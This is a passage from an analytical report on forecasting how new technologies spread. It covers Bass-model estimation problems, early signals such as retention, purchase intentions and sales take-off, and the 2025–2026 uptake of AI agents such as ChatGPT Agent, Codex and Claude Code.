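The first term is the starting level of sales, the second is growth through imitation, and the third is the slowdown as the product runs out of new customers. Only the third term distinguishes a high ceiling from a low one. When Quick has 8.5 adopters per 100 households, the three terms are 3.0, 3.0 and −0.3. The forecaster therefore has to infer the ceiling mostly from a slowdown of 0.3 households a year, which ordinary fluctuations in sales could easily hide.

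Statisticians call it ill-conditioning when the data contain too little information for the number of unknowns. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, measured its effects on twelve innovations by refitting the Bass model as they added later observations. On average, when observed penetration rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling on adopters (m) rose by about 5%, the coefficient of innovation (p) rose by 15% and the coefficient of imitation (q) fell by 10%. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last observation.

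The researchers then simulated sales that followed the Bass model, with some noise, and the estimates drifted by about the same amounts. So the drift can occur even if the model is correct. In realistic conditions, the estimates of m and p could be 20% too low and the estimate of q 30% too high.

Errors of that size can be hard to notice for years. For Quick, they would give m = 80, p = 0.024 and q = 0.494. Forecast sales would peak at 10.9 households a year instead of 11.1, and only about four months early, but total adoption would level off 20 households too low.

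*The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (Bemmaor and Lee, 2002) found that the estimated ceiling can rise or fall as data accumulate, depending on the shape of the real adoption curve. The estimate tends to fall if adoption has a longer tail of late adopters than the Bass model allows, and to rise if the tail is shorter. Forecasters can't add 20% to every early estimate, because they don't yet know the shape of the tail.

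Researchers generally distrust Bass model estimates that use only data from before sales peak. For Quick, waiting for the peak would take six years, and by then 46 households in 100 would have adopted. Lilien and colleagues point out that a company must make its critical investment decisions well before it has enough sales data.

Better methods of fitting the curve may improve forecasts somewhat. The simplest, ordinary least squares, tends to underestimate imitation, so many researchers prefer to fit the curve directly with nonlinear least squares. That method can settle on values that fit better than similar ones but are not the best overall. Langrené and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which genetic algorithms, which search more widely, gave unbiased estimates even from data before the peak. Even so, a wider search uses the same few observations, and many quite different curves may fit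 them almost equally well.

Another approach is to accept the uncertainty and measure it. Maier and Scherer did this for privately owned electric cars in Germany, using a Bayesian version of the Bass model. They began with a range of plausible values for p and q, based on earlier products, and gave more weight to the values that best matched the growing number of cars. The range of forecasts was wide at first and narrowed considerably as they added data up to January 2026. When they fitted the model with nonlinear least squares instead, the ranges were far too narrow and changed drastically with new data.

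Even the Bayesian model could not estimate the ceiling, m, so Maier and Scherer fixed it at 41 million cars, assuming that most private cars would eventually be electric. Other values of m made little difference to their updated forecasts up to 2040. This makes sense because they expect sales to keep growing until about 2056, so the ceiling would have little effect before 2040. It is too early to tell how accurate their forecasts are.

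### Does any model win?

To compare models fairly, researchers fit them to the early part of an adoption series and check their forecasts against the rest. *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (Meade and Islam, 2001) reviewed such comparisons and concluded that no single model is best for all products, and that simpler models tend to forecast better than complex ones.

Bemmaor and Lee's study shows why a more complex model can forecast less accurately than a simpler one. They compared the Bass model with a more flexible model that allows for differences between people and includes the Bass model as a special case. On data simulated with the flexible model, it gave better forecasts one, two and three periods ahead. On twelve real data sets, it was still better one period ahead, but its accuracy fell faster than the Bass model's at two and three. The extra flexibility let it follow recent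 data more closely but made its estimates less stable. Van den Bulte and Lilien had also found that adding parameters to the Bass model to improve it made the estimates drift more.

In a larger comparison, *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies* (MacRae, 2018) tested the Bass, logistic, Gompertz and log-logistic models on 25 series of declining use. The Bass and logistic models were consistently the best of the four, but over short horizons a straight line through the last three observations matched or beat them. These results may not apply to growth, particularly just after a launch, when sales are accelerating. But they show that forecasters should check that a diffusion model beats a simple extrapolation before relying on it.

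The Bass model did badly in a recent test on home solar panels. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), researchers fitted several models to 33 quarters of data and forecast the next five:

| Model | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Choice model of when people decide to adopt | 16% |
| Simpler model of individual adoption | 22% |
| Bass model of total adoption | 47% |

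The researchers attribute the Bass model's poor result to the early stage of adoption, before the S-shape had appeared. Their estimates of p and q put the peak about 24 years after the start of the data, which covered only eight years. Models of individual decisions can use information that adoption totals leave out, but outsiders rarely have such data when a product launches. The result also comes from one data set, in a study whose main purpose was to develop the winning model.

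Meade and Islam suggest judging a model by its short-term forecasts. This can identify a model that fits badly, but it can't determine how many households will eventually adopt. For example, a forecaster could predict Slow's sales quite well for four years with a curve that levels off at 30 households.

Researchers disagree about how to set the ceiling. Lilien and colleagues recommend estimating it separately, for example from a survey, and using sales data only for p and q. Meade and Islam found that a fixed ceiling estimated from the sales data was hard to improve on. Both could be right, since a survey can add information early on and sales data become more informative near the peak. Dediu simply assumed a ceiling of 100%, which worked much better for smartphones than for the iPhone.

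### Does combining forecasts help?

The best evidence for combining comes from averaging inputs of the same kind. In the 2013 study of electronics, averaging about five analogies worked better than relying on one. MacRae adjusted his 25 declining series to a common scale and averaged them, and the resulting curve forecast about as well as the Bass and logistic models.

MacRae then asked 250 British managers with forecasting experience to predict 12 of the series. Their combined forecasts were competitive with the best models, and the combined forecasts of managers who saw the data in tables were more accurate than those of any diffusion model. Managers who saw the same data as graphs did worse. Judgment did better here than Goodwin and colleagues would have expected, but the managers had past data to extend, which forecasters don't have before a launch.

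There is much less evidence for combining different methods, such as a survey, a panel of experts and a diffusion model. Goodwin and colleagues think forecasters need several methods because no single one can supply all the inputs. They also complain that most researchers praise one combination, usually after applying it to a single product. Combining can't help much if every method shares the same mistake. Five curves from successful products still leave out the failures, and the average of several forecasts that all assume a ceiling of 100% will be too high if the product is niche.

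### Price, new generations and abandonment

Most extensions of the Bass model require the forecaster to predict another variable, such as price. In 1994 Bass and two colleagues published a version that multiplies the chance of adopting by a factor that depends on changes in price and advertising. Suppose the price falls by 15% a year, as Tractica assumed for headsets, and each 1% cut speeds up adoption by 1%. The factor is then 1.15 every year, so adoption follows the same curve 15% faster. Quick reaches 89 households in year ten instead of 81, but its ceiling is still 100.

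A constant factor also can't be detected from the sales data, because it only makes p and q 15% larger, so a plain Bass model would fit just as well. Adding price can improve a forecast if the price starts to fall faster or slower and the forecaster anticipates the change. Price can also matter if lowering it attracts people who would never have bought the product at the old price, in which case m has to depend on price.

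New generations of a product can make growth look like decline. In 1987 Norton and Bass described how customers move from one generation to the next. Leaving out repeat purchases, their equations for two generations are:

customers on the first = m₁F₁(1 − F₂)

customers on the second = F₂(m₂ + m₁F₁)

Here m₁ is the market potential of the first generation, m₂ is how many extra customers the second can attract, and F₁ and F₂ measure how far each generation has spread. Suppose m₁ is 40 households, m₂ is 30, F₁ is 0.9 and F₂ is 0.5. The first generation has fallen from 36 households to 18, but the second has 33, so the category has grown to 51. Someone who tracked only the first generation would think the category was shrinking.

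Sales of a whole category can also fall for several years after rapid growth and then recover. Goodwin and colleagues report that the causes include economic slumps and buyers waiting for a better version. Most diffusion models have a single sales peak, so fitting one during such a fall can greatly underestimate the ceiling. The opposite mistake is to treat every fall as temporary, as IDC did with headsets.

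Sales differ from the number of people using a product because some people buy it more than once and others stop using it. Maier and Scherer warn against fitting adoption models to new car registrations, because someone who replaces one electric car with another is counted as a new adopter. Subtracting replacements requires knowing which buyers already own the product, and shipment figures don't include that information.

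A modeller can include abandonment by subtracting a fixed share of current users each year. Suppose Quick loses users at a rate of 20% a year and those who leave may come back. Active use then levels off at 54 households instead of 100. In year ten it is 39, compared with 81 in the original forecast. But in the first year it is 3.2, compared with 3.6, so a forecaster would see almost no sign of the problem in launch figures. Anyone who later fitted the plain Bass model to the number of active users would probably conclude that only about half of households could ever want the product, when in fact nearly all would try it and many would stop.

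## Which early signals separate hype from lasting use?

Launch sales are a poor predictor of how widely a technology will spread, so forecasters look at other early signals, such as press coverage, advance orders and how often buyers use the product. Most of these signals are strong before a technology succeeds, but many are just as strong before one fails.

### What makes a signal useful

A signal is useful only if it is much more common before successes than before failures. Suppose that one launch in five leads to lasting use. The product sells out in its first week before 80% of successes and 60% of failures. Retention holds steady for six months before 70% of successes and 10% of failures. Out of 100 launches, 20 succeed and 80 fail:

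| Signal | Seen before successes | Seen before failures | Chance of success with the signal | Chance without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sold out | 16 | 48 | 25% | 11% |
| Steady retention | 14 | 8 | 64% | 8% |

A sell-out is a weaker signal of success than steady retention. Seeing one raises the chance of success only from 20% to 25%. Someone who studied only the 20 successes would wrongly choose sell-outs as the better signal, because they came before more of those successes than steady retention did.

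The same calculation works with odds. Before any signal, the odds of success are 1 to 4, or 0.25. A signal multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, the share of successes that showed the signal divided by the share of failures that did. That ratio is 1.33 for a sell-out and 7 for steady retention.

Several weak signals can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. Three independent signals as weak as the sell-out would raise the chance of success to 37%. If the same burst of excitement produced all three, the second and third would add nothing and the chance would stay at 25%. Press coverage, web searches and advance orders probably reflect much of the same excitement.

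Estimating a likelihood ratio requires data on failures, and research on adoption mostly leaves failures out.

### Attention and advance orders

Press coverage does not reliably separate hype from lasting use. Editors cover a product because it is novel or because its maker is famous, and both were true of the iPhone, which was widely adopted, and of Google Glass, which was not. Search data have a similar problem, because searches for a new product come not only from possible buyers but also from students, investors, owners with a fault to fix, and people who have just read an article mocking it.

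Talk before a film's release tends to go with higher box-office sales. This signal is useful to a cinema because a blockbuster earns most of its money early, but it is less useful for a product whose makers hope to sell more in year five than in year one.

Appel, Libai and Muller (2019) studied how launch attention relates to later popularity, using five years of downloads from SourceForge, a site for free software. According to a summary in the lecture notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, downloads of the most popular programs typically rose to a peak and then fell. Downloads of less popular programs often declined from the day of release, sometimes with a smaller rise later. The researchers explained this by separating adoption driven by earlier users from adoption driven by outside influences such as advertising, reviews and social media posts, which were strongest at launch and then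 faded. The more popular a program became, the smaller the share of its downloads that came from these outside influences.

So the size of the first spike in downloads matters less than whether later downloads replace it as it fades. The researchers found that programs usually needed a launch push to become popular, but that the push alone was not enough. Their data include many unpopular products, which is rare in this field, although they left out programs with fewer than 200 downloads. Downloads are also a weak measure of use, and the findings may not apply to products like headsets, which cost more to try than free software.

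Advance orders are better evidence than attention because the customer has committed some money. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that forecasters may be able to use them to predict early adoption. Later adoption is harder to predict. People who order a product before anyone has reviewed it don't need other users to persuade them, so their orders are weak evidence of what everyone else will do.

A sell-out is even weaker evidence because it also depends on how many units the maker produced. A company with 10,000 units and 12,000 willing buyers sells out, while one with a million units and 600,000 willing buyers does not.

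### What people say they will buy

Companies rely heavily on surveys that ask people whether they intend to buy something. *Consumers’ Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) cites a study in which 70% to 90% of market-research firms' clients said they regularly measured purchase intentions. The paper reviews 60 years of research and concludes that intentions predict sales, but imperfectly. Some people who intend to buy lose their jobs or have to pay for a new roof, and others who had no plans to buy a car need one after an accident.

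People who don't plan to buy a product can account for more of its sales than people who do. Suppose 100 people in 1,000 plan to buy it, and 40% of them do. If only 5% of the other 900 buy it, they make 45 purchases, compared with the planners' 40. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) reports that many studies have found this pattern. A survey can therefore correctly identify the most likely buyers and still miss most of the sales.

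Armstrong and his co-authors tested whether forecasts based on people's intentions to buy are more accurate than a simple extrapolation of past sales. They used surveys about cars in France and the United States and about American wireless telephone service, and turned the answers into forecasts in four ways. All four were more accurate than the extrapolation on every data set, and averaging them cut the error by about a third. An earlier study by Lee, Elango and Schnaars found the opposite for cars and houses, so the question isn't entirely settled, but the newer study used more kinds of data and more methods.

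People already knew these products, so forecasters could compare earlier survey answers with what people went on to buy, and use the difference to correct the next survey. A new category has no such history at launch, so forecasters have to use a correction based on other products.

Alexander (2008), in *Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using*, tested how well such borrowing might work. He asked people about 28 entertainment and communication technologies and scored each by how new it seemed to those who planned to get it. A product scored high if it let people do new things, required them to change their behaviour, and left them unsure what its benefits were and whether they were worth the cost. Flat-screen televisions scored lowest and blogging services highest.

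Four months after the survey, 620 people reported whether they had acquired the products they had planned to get within six months. An estimated 28% to 37% of those who had planned to get a flat-screen television had done so, compared with 13% to 19% for blogging services. Applying the television rate to blogging would have predicted about twice as many adopters as there were. The gap between familiar and very new products was small soon after the survey and grew over time.

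People had two more months to carry out their plans, and only 38% of those invited to the follow-up took part, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The direction of the result is still a problem for launch forecasts, because a flagship product tends to be unfamiliar in the same ways that lowered follow-through. In related work, Alexander and two colleagues found that people about to acquire a very new product were also worse at predicting how much they would use it at first.

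The wording of a survey can make its predictions more accurate. In *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta (1997) looked for the conditions that make purchase intentions more accurate. Goodwin and colleagues report from the three researchers' later work that people predict their purchases better when asked about a particular brand rather than a whole category, and when they compare several versions of a product rather than judge one alone. Both kinds of question are hard to ask when a category has only one product. The survey itself also affects purchases, because people who have predicted that they will buy something become more likely to buy it.

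*Forecasting New Product Sales from Likelihood of Purchase Ratings* (Infosino, 1986) compared a mail survey taken a few weeks before a launch with what people bought afterwards. The company's promotion and distribution of the product had a significant effect on sales, so the same survey answers could lead to different sales under different launch plans.

A 2016 survey asked Americans whether they intended to buy a VR headset. The product was new, most people had never tried one, and the question was about headsets in general rather than a specific model. Existing evidence on purchase intentions suggested that far fewer people would buy a headset than said they would, but not how many fewer.

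### Price and take-off

Many successful products sell slowly for years before sales suddenly jump. Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, were the first to study this take-off systematically. Sales in the year of take-off rose by more than 400% on average. The managers they spoke to had little idea that take-offs happened and tended to forecast steady, straight-line growth.

The researchers date a take-off by when a category's percentage sales growth passes a threshold. The threshold is higher for categories that sell less, because growth from 1,000 units to 4,000 may still be insignificant. The rule gave the right year in over 90% of their categories.

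For 16 categories of household goods launched after the Second World War, the averages at take-off were:

| Measure | Average at take-off |
| --- | --- |
| Time since launch | 6 years |
| Price compared with launch price | 63% |
| Penetration | 1.7% |

Product categories launched before World War II took 18 years for sales to take off. Goodwin and colleagues, drawing on several studies, put the average for really new consumer products at about ten years. By either figure, weak first-year sales are normal even for products that later succeed. Smart glasses loosely fit this pattern, since their sales jumped more than a decade after Google Glass.

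Golder and Tellis then built a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a category will take off this year if it hasn't already. The main inputs are the category's price, penetration and year of introduction. The model's predictions of the take-off date were off by an average of 1.2 years when made a year ahead and 1.9 years when made at launch. They describe the launch result as a great improvement on simply assuming a six-year wait.

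The model predicts accurately when a category will take off, but a forecaster at a launch first needs to know whether it will. The average price and household penetration at take-off are calculated only from categories that took off, so they don't show how many others fell to 63% of their launch price, or reached 1.7% of households, and went no further. If failed categories reach those levels just as often as successful ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the levels can't distinguish the two. *Predicting Sales Takeoff for Whirlpool's New Personal Valet* (Tellis, Golder and Foster, 2012) describes how Whirlpool, the appliance maker, used the model to guide the testing and launch of a new product. A company in that position has to decide each year whether to keep paying for a product that isn't selling, and knowing the typical time to take-off helps only if the product is likely to take off.

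Cause and effect are also hard to separate, as Golder and Tellis acknowledge. A price cut can attract buyers, but rising sales also let a maker produce more cheaply and cut the price. Golder and Tellis also noticed that many take-offs happened when the price was near $1,000, $500 or $100, but these prices aren't adjusted for inflation, and $500 was a far larger share of a household's income in 1950 than in 1990.

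*The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2002) disputes that falling prices are the main cause of a sales takeoff. It examines American innovations from the past 150 years and argues that sales start low because the first versions are primitive. Sales take off as new firms enter the market and products improve, whether or not prices fall. On this view, the number of competitors is a better early signal than price. Smartphones became cheaper and attracted new makers at about the same time, so we can't tell from that case which explanation is right.

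Complementary products, such as games for a headset or apps for a phone, might matter too. Golder and Tellis list them among the factors their model leaves out. They are easy to count, but developers write programs for a device partly because they expect it to sell, so an early rush of programs may reflect the same optimistic forecasts everyone else has read. For example, businesses built many bots for Facebook's Messenger in 2016. Developers who keep updating their programs after the first year would be a better sign, because by then they know how much money they have made.

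### The dip after early growth

Even after take-off, a fall in sales does not necessarily mean that a technology has reached its limit. *Riding the Saddle* (Goldenberg, Libai and Muller, 2002) studied a pattern called a saddle, in which sales rise to an early peak, fall for several years, and then climb past that peak. A fall counted only if it lasted at least two years and sales dropped at least 10% from the peak, or 20% under a stricter rule. By these rules, between a third and a half of 32 American consumer electronics products had a saddle. The average saddle lasted five years, with sales down 32% at the lowest point.

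The researchers explain this temporary drop in sales, called a saddle, by dividing a new product's buyers into a small early market and a much larger main market, whose members talk mostly among themselves. If the early market runs out of buyers before the main market gets going, total sales fall. They tested this in a computer simulation of individuals who influence one another. More than half of the simulated products had a saddle when the two markets communicated little, but fewer than 5% did when people talked between markets almost as much as within their own.

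The saddle resembles the "chasm" that the consultant Geoffrey Moore described in 1991. Moore argued that the early majority, who want a product that works reliably, don't trust recommendations from the enthusiasts who bought it first, so a company must win over the early majority almost from scratch. A saddle by definition ends in recovery, but a product may never get out of Moore's chasm. When sales first start to fall, a company can't yet know whether they will recover.

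Chandrasekaran and Tellis (2011), in *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, treated the start of a fall in sales and the recovery as separate events, which allows for products that never recover. They followed ten products, from refrigerators to DVD players, in up to 19 countries. There were 156 cases in which a product took off in a country. Sales later fell in 148 of them, and in 120 of those 148, sales went on to pass their old peak.

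| | Electronics | Kitchen and laundry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years from take-off to the fall | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| Penetration when the fall began | 26% | 33% |
| Drop in the first year | 17% | 10% |
| Years until recovery, if there was one | 6.6 | 8.5 |

Electronics sales recovered less often, after about 36 of 52 falls. The reported percentages imply this rate of roughly seven in ten, compared with almost nine in ten for kitchen and laundry products. DVD player sales recovered in only one of the ten countries where they had fallen. Some recoveries may be missing because the data end in 2008, but a newer technology can also replace an electronic product before its sales recover.

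The study also tested whether sales fall because of a chasm, a gap between two kinds of buyer. If they do, each product's sales should begin to fall at a similar market penetration in every country. This was true for electronics but not for kitchen and laundry products, whose sales tended to fall during recessions. For both groups, falls were more likely when inventors were filing many important patents, perhaps because customers were waiting for a better model. For electronics, important patents also made recovery more likely, which fits the idea that people buy once the better model arrives.

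This supports Moore only in part. In the usual division of adopters, the early majority begins at 16% penetration, but electronics sales fell at 26% on average. Chandrasekaran and Tellis also cite research on when the main market begins to outnumber the early one. That point ranges from 3% to 33% depending on the product, so almost any early fall in sales could be called a chasm.

*Blazing Saddles* (Goldenberg, Libai and colleagues, 2006) found a clear dip in sales, or "saddle", in six of seven product categories, with mobile phones the exception. Weak communication between the early and mainstream markets clearly explained four of the six dips.

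These recovery rates apply to products that had already taken off and had typically reached a quarter or more of households. When headset sales began to fall in 2022, makers had shipped around 60 million at most worldwide in the previous six years, far fewer than a quarter of the world's households, so a seven-in-ten chance of recovery was not a reasonable starting estimate for headsets.

### What people do after they buy

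Retention is closer than any of these signals to the thing a forecaster wants to know, but a single early figure can mislead. Here are two invented apps, with the share of first-time users who are still using each one:

| Months after first use | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| App A | 40% | 35% | 33% | 32% | 32% |
| App B | 60% | 48% | 38% | 20% | 5% |

App B looks better for the first three months, but it keeps losing a fifth of its remaining users every month, whereas App A's losses have almost stopped. If each app attracts 100,000 newcomers a month, App A has more returning users from the eighth month on, and App B can never have more than 300,000. A forecaster should look for the point at which the retention curve flattens, which for many products takes longer than a launch season.

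Forecasters also have to measure retention for the specific activity they are predicting. Most Echo owners kept using their speakers, but few of those who tried buying by voice reportedly did so again. Repeat voice purchases were therefore a better signal for predicting voice shopping than continued use of the speaker.

Repeat purchases are most useful as a signal for products people buy often. Someone who is happy with a headset may not need another for four years. Subscription renewals provide a signal within a month or a year, though some people renew only because they forgot to cancel.

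Frequency of use should be judged against how often people need the product. Two uses a year might be a success for a translation earpiece, if both were on holiday, but would be a failure for a messaging app. Who the users are also matters. Early VR gamers played often, which was good evidence that gamers liked headsets but almost no evidence that people who don't play games would.

There is little published research on how often failed products had good retention in their first months, so the 10% in the invented example is a guess. The main argument for using retention as a signal is that a product most people abandon will eventually run out of new customers. But a category can still succeed after a product with poor retention. Few owners of Ray-Ban Stories kept using them, yet Meta's next version sold far better.

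### The five technologies in their first year

The table below scores each signal in roughly the first year after one prominent launch. "Unknown" means there seems to be no public figure good enough to judge it by.

| Signal | Smartphones (iPhone, 2007) | VR headsets (2016) | Smart glasses (Google Glass, 2013) | Voice assistants (Echo, 2014) | Chatbots (ChatGPT, 2022) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
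| Wide media or search attention | Present | Present | Present | Unknown | Present |
| Strong advance orders | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Absent |
| High purchase intentions | Unknown | Present | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Price cut of a third or more | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Programs from other companies | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Present |
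| Frequent use | Present | Present | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Steady retention | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Repeat purchase | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| *Lasting use on a large scale?* | *Yes* | *No* | *No* | *Yes, for simple tasks* | *Yes* |

Some of these scores are debatable. Apple cut the iPhone's price from $599 to $399 within three months, and headsets count as cheaper because Samsung gave many of them away. ChatGPT was free from the start, so it had no price to cut. The iPhone's score for frequent use is inferred from its being its owner's phone. Take-off is missing from the table because dating it requires several years of sales data.

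VR headsets have the most signals marked as present, and the iPhone had no App Store in its first year. Both successes and failures attracted attention beforehand. Steady retention, the most informative signal in the invented example, is unknown for all five. Companies have retention figures but rarely publish them.

Five chosen cases cannot validate a rule, even if a signal had matched every outcome. A signal decided by coin toss would match all five outcomes one time in 32. With eight such signals, the chance that at least one would match every outcome is more than one in five. A proper test would involve recording the first-year signals for every launch in a reference class and later checking which products people were still using.

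## What has happened since AI agents were launched?

An AI agent uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with several steps, whereas a chatbot mainly answers questions. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". A year later, The Information called this overly optimistic. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's two main agent products had more than 35 million weekly users.

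Nobody can score Altman's forecast because he didn't say how many agents he expected, in which companies, or how large a change would count as material. OpenAI did set numerical goals for one agent it launched that year.

### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 for paying subscribers. It worked through its own web browser and could do tasks such as building a financial model or buying the ingredients for a dinner party. A person who knew the project told The Information that it peaked at 4 million weekly users around its launch. A few months later it had fewer than 1 million.

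OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. ChatGPT had 680 million weekly users, so the goal was 68 million people, 17 times the agent's peak of 4 million at launch. Those 4 million were about 11% of the 35 million subscribers who used ChatGPT each week. Because the goal was almost twice the number of subscribers, OpenAI could have reached it only by opening the agent to people who didn't pay.

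By late 2025, OpenAI had also halved its forecast of that year's revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

The fall in weekly users limits how high retention could have been. Even if no newcomers had joined after the peak, fewer than a quarter of the 4 million could have been using the agent in any one week a few months later. Some of the others may still have used it once a month.

The Information's source said that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some subscribers didn't know the agent existed, and that it had problems with speed, reliability and security. Its name was also unhelpful, because ChatGPT could already browse the web and run code without the agent. OpenAI then turned to specialised agents with obvious purposes, such as Shopping Research.

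### Codex and ChatGPT Work

OpenAI launched Codex in April 2025 as a programming agent that people controlled by typing commands. It had about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026, according to *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. On 2 June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users, about 20% of them knowledge workers rather than developers.

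On 9 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that produces work such as spreadsheets and slide decks and can spend hours on a project. From then on, OpenAI counted the users of both products together. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reported the July figure, and 字母榜's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) reported the August one. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reported the latest figure, from OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September.

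| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Products counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | About 600,000 | Codex |
| 2 June | Over 5 million | Codex |
| 12 July | 6 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 21 July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| August | About 20 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 29 September | Over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The Next Web describes the early July milestones as counts of Codex users alone. But *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, by 董, reports that the count of 8 million a few days later covered both products, and *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (字母榜, 2026) reports the same of the other counts that month.

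The count took almost six weeks to rise from 5 to 6 million, then nine days to reach 10 million. On 9 July, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6, along with ChatGPT Work, and merged the separate Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app. A ChatGPT user who tried ChatGPT Work once that week could count as an agent user. 字母榜 noted that OpenAI had not explained what someone had to do to count as "active" in the July figures.

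OpenAI was promoting heavy use at the same time. When the count reached 6 million, OpenAI lifted a limit on how much subscribers could use the agents in a five-hour period, and it gave users fresh allowances each time the count passed another million. This probably brought back some people who would otherwise have waited.

The growth before July is therefore better evidence of demand for coding agents than the growth after it. The count rose 58-fold in nine months, from 600,000 to 35 million, but the first figure covered users of a programming tool, while the last includes people using a general feature of ChatGPT. The 35 million were about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI had once wanted ChatGPT Agent alone to reach more than three times that share.

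### Claude Code

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells a rival coding agent called Claude Code but does not seem to have published its number of weekly users. According to 虎嗅网, Claude Code had more than four times as many users as Codex in the first quarter of 2026. If Codex still had about 600,000 users then, Claude Code had more than 2.4 million.

Claude Code's annualized revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February 2026 to more than $14 billion in June, according to 字母榜. Growth then slowed sharply. The data firm TickerTrends estimated annualized revenue of $14.3 billion on 6 July and $15.1 billion on 10 August. It also estimated that Claude Code grew by 5.2% and Codex by 20.8% over the four weeks to 10 August.

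字母榜 explains this by saying that Claude Code had already won over the programmers who were easiest to convert. That is plausible, but Codex was growing quickly in the same market, so some customers may have preferred Codex that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reported that Anthropic as a whole also grew more slowly in the third quarter, but thought growth was probably picking up again in the fourth.

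*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the same filing that employers paid an average of less than $75 a month for each Claude Enterprise user who doesn't write code. This gives a clue about use outside programming. Anthropic also had 11,900 customers that spent more than $100,000. That doesn't necessarily mean their staff use Claude heavily, since at $75 a month each, a little over 110 users would cost $100,000 a year.

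### Dots

OpenAI first released its newest agents, called dots, in September (*Introducing dots*), but much of the public heard of them only in December. Each dot is a personal assistant that keeps working in the background. For example, it might detect that a television its owner just bought has dropped in price and prepare a refund request for the owner to approve.

At first, the only individual subscribers who could use dots were those on ChatGPT's Pro plan. Altman told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI learn how people used them. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan, saying more efficient models had made this possible.

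No count of dot users seems to be public. The first one will need careful reading because OpenAI has limited the supply of dots. They are also now on by default for companies on its Enterprise plan, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, so an employee can have a dot without ever giving it a task.

Dots, like ChatGPT Agent, are meant for almost everything, but they also look for ways to help before anyone asks. This could solve the problem of people not knowing what to do with an agent, but it could also annoy them. Google has launched a similar always-on assistant, Gemini Spark, and there seems to be no user count for it either.

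### Who uses Codex, and how much

The most detailed evidence on what people do with agents comes from OpenAI's records. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares Codex use among people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an employer, and OpenAI's staff. Software classified the requests so that the researchers didn't have to read them. The data run to 11 June, before ChatGPT Work came out.

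| | Personal accounts | Employer accounts | OpenAI staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of output | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

The first row is a share of everyone who used ChatGPT or Codex in those four weeks. Output is measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models generate. An agent that writes and tests a program generates far more text than a chatbot answering a question, so Codex's share of output is larger than its share of the tasks people use AI for.

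Output is also concentrated among a few heavy users. Among engineers with employer accounts, Codex produced 88.3% of all output, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's. The second figure is lower because it gives each engineer equal weight, and many didn't use Codex at all. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. A vendor could therefore truthfully tell investors that agents produce most of its customers' output, even if most of those customers' employees have never used one.

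People who use Codex are giving it larger tasks. A model estimated how long each request would take an experienced person. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. Over the same period, the share who made at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

These figures count what people asked Codex to do, whether or not it finished, so they measure ambition better than success. They come from a small sample of users who let OpenAI train models on their data. Users need only one large request a month to be counted, so someone who tried Codex on one big project and gave up would be included.

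Johnston and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's staff show what agent use might look like once most obstacles are gone. In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their output, and within another month about 75%. But OpenAI ran training sessions, encouraged everyone to use Codex and didn't limit their usage. Few employers would do all of that for a product they pay for. The study therefore shows that lawyers and recruiters can switch to an agent quickly, but gives little idea of how many will.

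### Trying an agent and keeping it

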